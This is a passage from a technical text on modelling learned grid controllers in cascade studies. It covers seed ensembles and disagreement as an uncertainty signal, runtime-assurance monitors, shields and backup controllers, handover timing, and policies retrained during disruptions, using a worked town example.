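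Neural networks, which have far more parameters than this, have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary images did not predict its score on distorted ones. On average, a pair of networks gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of a set of photographs with unusual settings.

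Differences like these can be large in closed loop. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested four copies of a policy that moves a robot arm to pick up a ball. The copies were trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, and their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%. On the real arm, they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal the failures to start, because the person giving them always moved.

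In the town, the policy's second unit stays off throughout the training range, so training never changes its weight from the random starting value.

### Building the ensemble

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several policies with different seeds, training data and architectures, or ask the vendor for the other policies it trained.
2. Discard any that score clearly worse than the rest in the training conditions.
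3. Run each remaining policy through the full simulation, using the same disruptions for all of them.
4. Report the outcome for every policy, as well as any average.

The most common kind is a deep ensemble, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines as several models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each policy also trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the original examples. Neither method adds examples from outside the data, so every bootstrap sample of the town's records still contains nothing above 110 MW.

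Changing the architecture can reveal more than changing the seed. De Jong and colleagues trained five copies of each network. Accuracy on the held-out outages had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points among copies of the same network, while the plain and graph designs differed by about 30 points. Someone who trained only the five plain networks would have seen nearly identical scores of about 35% and might have concluded that no learned controller could do better.

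The ensemble should also go through any selection process the vendor uses. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies that learned different ways to insert a peg, depending on the random seed used in training. Some dropped the peg and caught it, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real robot. The researchers added noise to each policy's actions and kept the policy that still succeeded most often. If a vendor does this, the installed policy probably performs better than the average policy in an unselected ensemble.

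### Five policies for the town

Suppose a modeller trains five policies for the town. They are identical up to 110 MW, where each disconnects exactly the right amount, and they differ only in the weight of the second unit. The first is the town's original policy. At 120 MW, when the town needs to disconnect 20 MW, the results are:

| Policy | Disconnected | Load lost | Hours without water |
|---|---|---|---|
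| 1 | 5 MW | 120 MW | 4 |
| 2 | 9 MW | 120 MW | 4 |
| 3 | 18 MW | 120 MW | 4 |
| 4 | 22 MW | 22 MW | 0 |
| 5 | 26 MW | 26 MW | 0 |
| Average of the five outcomes | – | 81.6 MW | 2.4 |
| One policy using the average action | 16 MW | 120 MW | 4 |

Averaging the actions gives 16 MW, which is too little, so the simulation predicts a blackout and does not show that two of the five policies would have prevented it. Averaging can also hide a blackout. If the five policies disconnected 5, 9, 18, 30 and 40 MW, the average would be 20.4 MW and the town would appear safe, although three of the five policies would fail to prevent a blackout. Averaging the actions simulates a sixth controller that nobody trained, so a modeller should average the outcomes instead. The only exception is a town whose installed controller is itself an ensemble that averages its members' actions.

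Even the average loss of 81.6 MW can be misleading, because no policy produces it. Depending on the policy, the town loses either everything or a little over 20 MW, so a planner needs to see both clusters and how many policies fall in each.

If ten towns share a vendor, each run should use the same policy in all of them. All ten towns then lose power in three of the five runs. If the modeller drew a policy separately for each town, that would happen in only 0.6% of runs.

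### How many policies are enough

Three failures in five suggest a failure probability of 60%, but the evidence is weak. The usual 95% interval for the town runs from roughly 15%, where three or more failures in five would have only a 2.5% chance, to roughly 95%, where three or fewer would. If surviving policies disconnect 24 MW on average, as the two in the table do, the expected loss over that interval ranges from 38 to 115 MW.

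| Policies trained | Policies that lose the town | 95% interval for the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% |
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% |
| 50 | 30 | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |

Even if none of the five policies had failed, the failure probability could still be as high as 45%. Small samples also mislead people who compare training methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of a standard set of video games in which comparisons based on five runs per game made a meaningless change look like an improvement more than half the time.

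The computation and storage required grow in proportion to the number of policies. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, lists one training run and one stored network for each member of the ensemble, plus one evaluation per member for every case. In a cascade study, each evaluation is a whole simulation. At Marchesini and colleagues' limit of 48 hours per policy, training 20 policies takes 40 days on one machine, or two days on 20 machines. With the faster grid simulator, the thousand runs that take about five hours with one policy would take about a day with five. The modeller can save time by skipping disruptions in which the grid collapses even under the best possible response, since every policy fails in those.

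An ensemble takes less computation if its members share most of their weights in one network. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble, one such method, gave probabilities as accurate as those of full deep ensembles when the data shifted. Those tests used tabular data, not controllers, and members that share weights are less likely to reveal different behaviour in a grid.

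If the simulation includes chance events, one run per policy can't show whether a failure came from the policy or from bad luck. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the companion to Cowling's study, repeated trials with unchanged networks. Among networks that succeeded at least once, the result changed in 40 of 100 repeated trials. Running each policy many times through the same set of random events separates the two causes. Extra runs don't narrow the interval in the table, because it depends on the number of policies.

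### Whether disagreement is a warning sign

So far the ensemble has served to estimate outcomes. Many researchers also use it as an alarm, on the theory that policies trained on the same data will agree in familiar states and disagree in unfamiliar ones. For M policies whose actions in state s are aₘ(s), with an average of ā(s), the usual measure is the variance:

d(s) = (1/M) Σ (aₘ(s) − ā(s))²

For the town's five policies, the variance is zero up to 110 MW and 62 MW² at 120 MW, a standard deviation of 7.9 MW. The alarm works here, but studies from 2025 and 2026 found that it is unreliable in general.

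The most favourable result comes from *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026), which tests a network that predicts how fast a fusion plasma becomes unstable. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases where the ensemble members agreed most and 18.3 in the quarter where they agreed least. The ranges based on their disagreement also widened in unfamiliar conditions, but were still too narrow for the most extreme cases.

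Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested models that predict the consequences of a simulated robot's actions. For five copies trained with different seeds, the rank correlation between the copies' disagreement and their error was 0.68 when the robot behaved much as it had in training. When the robot acted at random, the correlation was 0.03, so disagreement gave almost no indication of error in the unfamiliar conditions where a modeller would want it. Two other families of models did better over a mix of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42.

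Disagreement was mediocre at detecting faults in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), which compared eight detection methods on a simulated moon landing with nine kinds of injected sensor, engine and other faults. Each method's score is how often it rated a faulty moment as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Disagreement scored 0.72, and the best method, which compares the predicted next state with the actual one, scored 0.87. Mittag and colleagues warn that disagreement is not a calibrated probability, so a modeller can't convert it directly into a chance of failure.

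Graph networks are a particular concern because they performed best on de Jong and colleagues' unfamiliar outages. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) reports that, on eight datasets, independently trained graph networks made almost the same predictions, even in shifted conditions where their errors grew. Ensembles of ten networks gave virtually the same results as ensembles of five. When estimating traffic speeds between sensors on a road network, the ensemble gave worse probabilities than a baseline that made the same forecast everywhere. Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to the way graph networks combine information from neighbouring points, which smooths their predictions and limits how much the members can differ. Five graph networks that agree about an unfamiliar outage are therefore weak evidence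 that they are right.

Young gives a more basic reason for caution: disagreement depends on how the engineers train the networks. In one experiment, the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368 during training, but the estimate from eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because all eight converged on the same hedged answer. Young also proves that for linear models with more parameters than examples, the variance in an unseen direction is proportional to the square of the scale of the starting weights, and engineers choose that scale for convenience.

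The town's policies behave like these linear models. If the second unit's starting weights were half as large, the five policies would disconnect 12.5, 14.5, 19, 21 and 23 MW at 120 MW of demand. The standard deviation would halve, but the same three policies would still lose the town.

Disagreement can also be small just outside the training range, where a small error may be enough to start a cascade. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) found that a deep ensemble followed the general trend of uncertainty outside its training data but was overconfident at the border. At 111 MW, the town's five policies disconnect 9.5, 9.9, 10.8, 11.2 and 11.6 MW. Their standard deviation is only 0.8 MW, a tenth of its value at 120 MW, so an alarm set at 2 MW would not go off. But the town needs to disconnect 11 MW, so the same three policies black it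 out. Running each policy through the cascade reveals this, so the spread of outcomes is a better guide than the spread of actions. High disagreement is still a good reason to examine a state closely, and some control systems use it to switch to a backup, but low disagreement does not justify skipping a state.

### When every policy is wrong together

The policies in an ensemble usually share training data and a simulator, so they also share any errors in these. Suppose the training simulator let each of the town's lines carry 55 MW before tripping, instead of the real limit of 50 MW. No policy would then learn to disconnect anyone at demands up to 110 MW. At 108 MW, all five would do nothing, each line would carry 54 MW, and the real town would lose power. The disagreement in this state, which is well inside the training range, would be zero. Adding seeds can't expose an error like this,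 but training some of the policies in a different simulator might.

D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator because retraining with small changes produces only some of the models that would fit the data. The spread among the policies is therefore better treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. If every policy loses the town, the modeller has found a serious risk. Even if they all save it, a policy trained with a different architecture or reward might not.

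The modeller's ensemble also describes controllers that the town might have, rather than the one it has. Even as a measure of the modeller's uncertainty, the 60% failure probability assumes that the installed policy came from a training process like the modeller's. If a vendor used its own data, reward or simulator, all or none of the policies it produces may fail, and the 15% to 95% interval would not account for that difference.

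## Adding the monitor and the backup controller to the model

Another device may overrule the policy, however the modeller represents it, as the safety guards on Interstate 24 sometimes do. A cascade model that omits such devices can predict blackouts they would prevent and miss failures they would cause.

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. A simple supervisor that they trust checks a complex policy that they don't, and overrides it when necessary. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the safety argument should rest on the supervisor alone, so that the owner can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the argument. A working supervisor also helps a modeller who doesn't know the policy, because it limits the damage whatever the policy does. However, the paper warns that a widely used way of certifying these systems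 violates the conditions for such an argument, so the modeller has to work out whether the supervisor would function in the disruption.

### The Simplex architecture

Most of these designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, and a simpler backup controller that has a safety proof. A monitor, also called the decision module, chooses which one controls the system.

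The monitor's choice of controller depends on three nested sets of states, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) explains for mobile networks. The safe set contains the states in which the system breaks no limits. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. It is smaller than the safe set if the backup is too weak to hold the system at the edge of that set. The trigger set is smaller still, and the monitor hands control to the backup when the state leaves it. The state keeps changing while the monitor reacts, so the margin between the trigger set and the recoverable set must cover the furthest the state could move in that time.

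Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, write the switching rule for a delivery robot in a form that also covers switching back:

use the advanced controller if x′ ∈ S and t ≥ t_b + T_d; otherwise use the backup

Here x′ is the state that the advanced controller's action would lead to after one control period, and S is the recoverable region, which engineers compute in advance with methods such as reachability analysis. The backup takes over at time t_b and keeps control for at least T_d, the dwell time. Without it, control could switch rapidly between the advanced controller and the backup, which can make a system unstable even if each controller alone would keep it stable.

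### Neural, black-box and distributed versions

In neural Simplex, the advanced controller is a neural network. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested such a controller, which regulates the voltage of a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid. In the simplest set-up, the network brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 milliseconds for the backup controller.

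The monitor's timing was tested by replacing the network with a controller that steadily raised the voltage. The monitor switched to the backup after 127.4 control steps on average. Without it, the voltage would have left its safe range after 130.2, a margin of about 9 milliseconds. A search for states in which small input errors would make the network fail found 19 across three set-ups. All 19 led to a violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the monitor.

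The monitor and the backup ran beside the simulated equipment, while the network ran on a distant computer. A broken connection would have removed the network but left the backup working, which is useful in a disruption. However, Damare and colleagues needed a separate safety proof for each set-up, so a proof for a microgrid connected to the main grid does not cover the same microgrid after a cascade has cut it off.

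Black-box Simplex designs don't require a safety proof for the backup in advance. They check a proposed sequence of commands while the system is running and use a stored safe sequence if the check runs out of time, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026). The check can use the current state of a damaged grid but may miss its deadline. The paper's own design computes the recoverable regions of several backups in advance and chooses among the backups at run time. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

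*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives each controller in a group its own backup and monitor. In a regional model, one site can then run on its backup while its neighbours still run the learned policy.

Some supervisors adjust the policy's action instead of switching controllers, which changes the cascade estimate. At a demand of 120 MW, the town must disconnect 20 MW to keep its power, but its policy proposes disconnecting only 5 MW. Suppose the backup would disconnect 25 MW. A Simplex monitor would apply the full 25 MW, while a safety filter, which changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires, would apply 20 MW. A blending design takes a weighted average of the two controllers' actions. With equal weights, it would disconnect 15 MW and the town would lose power, although the backup alone would have prevented this.

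*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes another variation for self-driving cars. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the violated limit back to the learned component, which can propose a new action. The backup acts only if the new proposal also fails the check. If a power grid's controller worked this way, a modeller who assumed that every rejection leads to the backup would overestimate how often customers lose power.

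### Shields that veto single actions

A shield checks each action separately by simulating the grid one step ahead, and rejects the action if a line would become overloaded. The outcome depends on what replaces the rejected action. In the town, a shield would reject the policy's choice to disconnect 5 MW at a demand of 120 MW, because the lines would still be overloaded. If the shield replaces a rejected action with doing nothing, the controller disconnects nobody and the town still loses power.

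*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tests such a shield in Grid2Op. After a forced line outage on the 14-bus grid, the policy survived 50 of 200 steps on average without the shield and 158 with it. These results are tentative because each average comes from 20 episodes and the paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. On the paper's large grid, the policy survived all 200 steps with or without the shield, so that test provides no evidence that the shield prevents collapse. The small-grid results also contradict the paper's description of the shield as a hard guarantee, because the highest line loading in an episode averaged 1.14 with the shield, well above the limit it is supposed to enforce.

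*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) provides a stronger test of the method. It ran each controller on 52 week-long scenarios with 20 random seeds, or 1,040 runs. When a line's loading passes 0.9, a neural network ranks 2,030 possible actions. The program simulates them in order and takes the first that brings every line below 0.9, or does nothing if none does. The controller scored 43.8 on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing every run scores 80. The median survival time was 1,293 of 2,016 steps, or about four and a half days. Many runs therefore still ended in collapse, even though the program simulated every action before using it.

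A second version also simulated the loss of each line after each of the ten best actions, leaving out one line whose loss always causes a collapse. Its mean score was 44.4, but its median score was slightly lower than the first version's. The scores varied by more than 3 points between seeds, so the difference could be chance. The paper doesn't include a version of the network without the one-step simulation, so its results don't show how much this check helps.

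The best direct comparison of controllers with and without a shield comes from medicine. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested policies that recommend insulin and meals on simulated diabetes patients who were not used in training. The tests covered 72 settings, combining eight training methods, three types of diabetes or treatment and three age groups. With the shield, two of the stronger methods increased the time that patients' glucose stayed in a healthy range by 13% to 14%. That shield forecasts each patient's glucose with a model that adapts to the patient, whereas a grid shield with a fixed model may forecast with the wrong set of lines in service after an outage.

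Kwon and colleagues also turn the forecasts off when glucose is just above the emergency threshold, because small errors there made the shield overreact. A modeller should ask the vendor about exceptions like this, since the policy acts unsupervised in those states.

The modeller also has to decide what information the shield has. If the shield uses the same simulator as the cascade study, its predictions will be unrealistically accurate. It is better to give the shield its own copy of the grid model and update that copy only when the real operator would learn of an outage.

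Several shields can also approve actions that are safe separately but not together. Suppose two controllers each try to move 10 MW onto a line with 15 MW to spare. Each shield checks its own controller's action as if the other controller were doing nothing, so both approve, and the line ends up 5 MW over its limit. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes this as an unsolved problem in telecommunication networks, where controllers with different goals share the same equipment.

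### Timing the handover in the town

To include a supervisor in a cascade model, the modeller needs to know

- how long the monitor takes to detect a problem,
- how long the switch takes,
- the states in which the backup works,
- how often the monitor raises a false alarm,
- what happens when it loses its sensors, and
- how many sites could switch at once.

Suppose engineers give the town a backup controller that disconnects 25 MW when ρ passes 1.1, the upper end of the policy's training range. An overloaded line trips after 60 seconds. The monitor reads demand every 30 seconds, and switching to the backup takes 20 seconds.

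When demand jumps to 120 MW, ρ is 1.2 and the policy disconnects only 5 MW, which leaves the lines overloaded. In the worst case, the jump comes just after a reading, and the monitor detects it 30 seconds later. The backup acts after 30 + 20 = 50 seconds, with 10 seconds to spare. The lines then carry 95 MW, and the town loses 25 MW but keeps its water.

Suppose the disruption also damages communications, so that readings arrive only every 60 seconds. The backup may then act as late as 60 + 20 = 80 seconds after the jump, by which time the lines have tripped. The monitor no longer guarantees the town's safety, but it still protects the town if a reading arrives within 40 seconds of the jump. If the timing is random, the probability of this is 40/60, or two-thirds.

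| Monitor at a demand of 120 MW | Load lost | Hours without water |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 MW | 4 |
| Reading every 30 seconds | 25 MW | 0 |
| Reading every 60 seconds, arriving within 40 seconds of the jump | 25 MW | 0 |
| Reading every 60 seconds, arriving later | 120 MW | 4 |

With the 60-second interval, the average loss is about 57 MW. The uncertainty about the loss comes entirely from the timing, and would remain even if the modeller knew the policy exactly. With the 30-second interval, the modeller doesn't need to know the policy, because the town ends up with 25 MW disconnected whatever the policy does in the first 50 seconds. For ten such towns, the total is 250 MW, compared with the range of 200 to 1,200 MW from the equipment limits.

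The calculation assumes that the monitor reaches its verdict instantly. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, allow each check to take up to one sampling interval. They prove that a monitor can then give a warning in time if it predicts the system's behaviour over

2ε + h

where ε is the sampling interval and h is the time needed to act. For the town this is 2 × 30 + 20 = 80 seconds. The town's monitor makes no predictions, so if its check took a full 30 seconds, the backup could act 80 seconds after the jump and the town would lose power.

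Data from a mobile network show why the model should include the delay of the whole control loop. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) reports that delivering a command took a median of 265 milliseconds. The estimated delay of the whole loop was about 7 seconds, mainly because the controllers act only every 5 seconds. A modeller who used the delivery time alone would underestimate the delay by a factor of about 26. The study used a dwell time of 8 seconds so that the effect of one switch would be visible before the next.

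A grid simulator with five-minute steps can't represent which of two events happens first when one takes 50 seconds and the other takes 60. The modeller can instead calculate the outcome separately, as above, and enter it in the simulation as a rule or a probability.

### The states in which the backup works

The town's backup always disconnects 25 MW, which is enough only up to a demand of 125 MW. At 130 MW, the monitor switches to the backup on time, but the lines still carry 105 MW and the town loses all its power. The backup therefore works only up to 15 MW beyond the policy's training range.

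Some states below the trigger are also unsafe. A policy trained in the simulator with the wrong line limit of 55 MW disconnects nobody at a demand of 108 MW. Since ρ is 1.08, the monitor does not switch to the backup controller, and the town loses power even though the backup is working. A modeller should therefore check for unsafe states that do not trigger the monitor.

A backup that adjusts power instead of disconnecting customers can also be too slow or too weak. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) tested safety filters on inverters in a simulated 39-bus grid. The filters limited frequency changes using only local measurements, but the frequency could still leave its permitted range if the filters reacted slowly or the inverters reached their power limits.

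The modeller has to simulate the backup controller too, but its rules are usually simple enough to program. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes backups for several sectors. In power, the backup rotates disconnections between districts, exempts clinics and lifts, and returns to conventional generator settings that can withstand the loss of any single component (the N-1 standard). Traffic signals switch to fixed-time plans. A cascading failure can remove the conditions these backups need. A grid that has already lost several lines may have no settings that withstand another loss, and a fixed-time plan cannot run at a junction without electricity.

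### False alarms and switching back

A more sensitive monitor catches more failures but overrides the policy more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose the monitor has its own demand sensor, which can be wrong by up to 5 MW in either direction. At a true demand of 114 MW, the sensor may read 109 MW, so the monitor does not switch to the backup. The policy disconnects 8 MW instead of the 14 MW needed, and the town loses power. Lowering the trigger to ρ = 1.05 prevents this. But at a true demand of 101 MW, the sensor may read 106 MW, which now triggers the backup, and it disconnects 25 MW when the policy would have correctly disconnected 1 MW.

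The rule for returning control to the policy needs the same care. If the monitor measures the flow on the lines instead of customers' demand, it reads 95 MW after the backup has acted, and a simple rule would return control to the policy. The policy still disconnects only 5 MW at a demand of 120 MW, so the flow would rise to 115 MW, the backup would take over again, and 20 MW of customers would repeatedly lose and regain power. Jäger and colleagues' rule for the delivery robot avoids this by predicting what the policy would do before giving it control.

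Switching back too late also causes damage. Some data centres have equipment that counts voltage disturbances and typically moves the site to backup power after three in one minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. These are ordinary protection devices, not learned controllers, but they follow the same kind of rule. In 2024, according to Power Magazine, this equipment responded to a power line's automatic attempts to reconnect after a fault, and about a gigawatt of demand stayed off the grid for hours. A model that includes the switch to backup but not the manual return would miss most of that event.

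### Monitors without sensors

A cascade can cut off the measurements a monitor needs. If the monitor uses the same demand sensor as the town's policy, a sensor stuck at 90 MW stops both from reacting. As Al-Eryani shows, a monitor without enough trustworthy measurements must give up either safety or availability, because it can't distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one.

When engineers program the response to missing data, they choose between protecting the town in a disruption and avoiding needless disconnections on ordinary days. If a missing reading triggers the town's backup, the town is safe at any demand up to 125 MW, but every broken sensor on an ordinary day disconnects 25 MW of customers. If the policy stays in control, a broken sensor disconnects no one on an ordinary day but may black out the whole town in a disruption. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with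 Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that components report explicitly when their observations are missing. The modeller needs to know whether the installed components do this, because the monitor will classify a sensor that repeats its last value as working.

A backup reached over a communications link can fail at the same time as the learned controller. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the San Francisco power failure, during which Waymo's cars depended on confirmation from people, also knocked out cellular networks. In a multi-sector model, the link to the backup should therefore depend on the simulated power supply of the communications network.

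### Many sites switching at once

When a storm pushes ten towns to 120 MW each at the same time, their backup controllers disconnect a total of 250 MW within seconds of each other. This is far better than losing all 1,200 MW, but it removes about a fifth of the region's demand almost instantly, so generators produce too much power until operators reduce their output. A model that treats each town separately will not show this combined effect.

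Data centres in Northern Virginia caused a disturbance of this kind on 22 July 2026. After a fault on a 230 kV line, many of them switched to backup power to protect their own equipment, according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*. The sudden loss of demand disturbed the grid's voltage, which made another 1,099 MW of data centres switch. PJM, the regional grid operator, put the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of its load at the time. It reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes. In an earlier, milder event described in NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, voltage rose to 7% above its nominal value until operators disconnected equipment that was supporting it.

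To reproduce a second wave of switching, the modeller has to recompute the grid's state after each group of sites switches and then recheck the remaining monitors. Small random differences in the sites' reading times and thresholds also matter, because with identical settings every site in the model switches at the same instant.

Sites may also share one backup. Suppose the ten towns have no automatic backups, and a single operator disconnects the 25 MW in each, taking 20 seconds per town. If the alarms all arrive after 30 seconds, the operator finishes the first town at 50 seconds but would not finish the second until 70 seconds, after its lines have tripped. The region loses 25 MW in the first town and 120 MW in each of the other nine, a total of 1,105 MW. A model of a shared backup therefore needs a queue that accounts for the number of operators and the time each request takes.

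Separate backups that run the same software can fail together, just as copies of one policy can. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main worry about simultaneous failures is shared software faults. The modeller should therefore make one random draw for such a fault and apply it to all sites with the same backup software.

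## Modelling controllers that are retrained during a disruption

The town's policy has so far stayed the same throughout every disruption, but some learned controllers change while in service. Suppose the town has no backup controller and its policy learns from its failures. After each blackout at a demand of 120 MW, the policy increases the load it disconnects at that demand by 10 MW. During one stormy month, the neighbouring substation fails four times.

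| Event | Disconnected | Load lost | Frozen model: load lost | Model of the adapted policy: load lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 MW | 120 MW | 120 MW | 25 MW |
| 2 | 15 MW | 120 MW | 120 MW | 25 MW |
| 3 | 25 MW | 25 MW | 120 MW | 25 MW |
| 4 | 25 MW | 25 MW | 120 MW | 25 MW |

The town goes eight hours without water. The frozen model runs the original policy in all four events, so it is wrong from the third event on and predicts 16 hours. A modeller who obtains the adapted policy after the storms and runs it for all four events misses both blackouts and predicts no hours without water.

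The simulation has to run the learning process as well as the policy to reproduce the sequence. It must include the learning rule, the data stream, the delay before an update takes effect, the acceptance test for updates, and the rule for rolling back to an earlier version. The delay alone can change the result. If engineers install updates overnight and the substation fails three times in one day, the policy disconnects 5 MW and the town loses power each time.

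### What the simulation needs in four cases

The table gives typical entries, and the modeller should ask the vendor for the actual ones.

| Controller | Learning rule | Data stream | Delay | Acceptance test | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | None | Until the next software release | Before installation | Earlier release |
| Retrained on a schedule | Full training run at set times | Recent records, forecasts or a simulator | Wait for the next run, plus its length | Score on held-back data | Previous network |
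| Adapts from a few observations | Adjusts a small part of the network, or only its memory | Latest measurements or a few simulated runs | One step to half an hour | Simulated runs, if any | Starting version |
| Learns continuously | Small change to the weights at every step | Live measurements | One step | Checks on the data | Saved copy |

A recurrent policy, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can adapt without any change to its weights. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a controller for hotel cooling valves that receives a learned summary of its last 20 steps, or 100 minutes. If a simulation starts at the moment of failure with an empty memory, the simulated controller behaves differently from the real one, so the modeller should first simulate enough normal operation to fill the memory.

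### Adapting from a few observations

Meta-learning trains a policy on many versions of a task so that it needs only a small adjustment for a new one. *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a simulated 300-bus grid in which voltage stays low after a fault because air-conditioner motors stall. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy chooses how much load to disconnect at each of 46 buses. It receives measurements and a latent vector, a short list of numbers that encodes the current condition of the grid.

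Training takes 11.6 hours on 1,152 processor cores the day before the policy is needed. In the last hour before use, a program searches for the latent vector that works best on the forecast grid against 102 simulated faults. The search takes 14.1 minutes and does not change the network's weights. Huang and colleagues ran 1,440 tests, some in conditions well outside the training range, and the adapted policy scored higher than a policy without this step in about 95% of them. In 88 tests, it restored the voltage to the required level when the other policy did not.

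The policy adapts before the fault, and each test lasts only eight seconds, so a modeller should treat the policy as frozen during the fault. If a line trips, finding a new vector takes another 14 minutes and helps only if the operator's grid model already accounts for the lost line. The simulation should keep using the old vector until a new one is found.

Meta-learning can also help after a blackout. In *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026) trained a policy to restore power to customers in a district cut off from the main grid, using batteries, a small turbine, solar panels and wind. The policy needed two to four practice runs to adapt to a new task, compared with 15 to 20 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Over 15 scenarios, it restored 96% of the load on average, while an optimisation program that replanned as forecasts changed restored 82%.

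A practice run is a whole six-hour restoration, so a real blackout is too short for the policy to adapt by trial and error. It has to practise in a simulator, which took about 25 to 30 minutes of computation per task. The tasks differed in how much power customers needed, but the network's connections stayed fixed during each restoration, so the results are weak evidence of how well the policy would adapt to new damage. On one of the six test tasks listed, the adapting policy initially performed well below one trained from scratch, although the paper describes the adapting policy's start as better in every case.

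*Stochastic Dynamic Power Dispatch with High Generalization and Few-Shot Adaption* (2024) reports a similar weakness. When generators suddenly started or stopped, the unit that balances supply and demand exceeded its limits early in the adaptation, before the policy found a workable solution. A cascade model should include these early steps, because a relay may trip during them.

Even a fast update can finish too late. *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems* (2026) tests neural networks that estimate voltages across a local grid. After five switches changed, retuning took 31 seconds for voltage magnitudes and 44 seconds for voltage angles, compared with 1,480 and 947 seconds for the original training. If the two updates run one after the other, they take 75 seconds, which is too slow for the town because its overloaded lines trip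 after 60 seconds.

### Retraining on a schedule

*Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for the 14 gates, now operated by people, between Ringkøbing Fjord in Denmark and the North Sea. Every six hours, a program uses a new forecast of sea level and wind to learn a new strategy in a simulation of the fjord. The old strategy stays in control until the new one is ready. The controller acts every ten minutes, so each strategy makes at least 36 decisions. In simulated normal, high and low seas, the learned controllers met the safety requirements, but a simpler baseline did not.

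A modeller studying a flood has to copy the simulation that the controller learns from, including its errors. Kristjansen and colleagues represent the streams that feed the fjord by an average flow for each month, which leaves out extreme rainfall and sudden snowmelt. Each retraining starts from the measured water level, so it accounts for water that has already arrived, but the new strategy will still be based on an underestimate of the water to come.

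In the hotel system of Ali and colleagues, a program retrains the valve controller at 02:00 each night, making up to 10,000 updates with the day's records and older ones. It scores the new network on Sundays held out of training and, if it accepts the network, replaces the old one between two decisions. Rolling back means copying the old file into place. For now, the controller only logs its recommendations for 104 units and moves no valves.

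In a simulation of a system like this, a ten-hour disruption that began at 03:00 would end before the policy had learned anything from it. If the held-out Sundays were all ordinary, the acceptance test could also pass a network that handles disruptions worse than its predecessor, or reject one that handles them better.

### Continuous learning and the shock of 2020

Every five minutes, Ali and colleagues' temperature forecaster compares its last forecast with the new reading and adjusts its weights by one small step. It started from random weights and settled within a week, with average errors of 0.11 to 0.39 °C depending on the equipment.

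Some systems learn faster once they detect that conditions have changed. *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (2026) describes a program that tunes network settings by searching near the best ones found so far. If its measure of poor performance stays far above the recent best for several readings in a row, the program abandons that region and starts searching another. The simulation needs to include how many readings this takes, because the controller keeps searching in the wrong place until then.

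Electricity forecasting during the 2020 lockdown in France shows how much retraining can help in a real shock. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude of EDF, the main French electricity supplier, studied it in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020). Their standard model, trained on data up to August 2019, had an average error of 1.39% before the lockdown and 4.83% in its first month. Experts had to correct such forecasts by hand.

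Obst and colleagues later replayed the period with models that updated themselves as new data arrived:

| Model | Error, 16 March to 15 April | Error, 16 April to 7 June |
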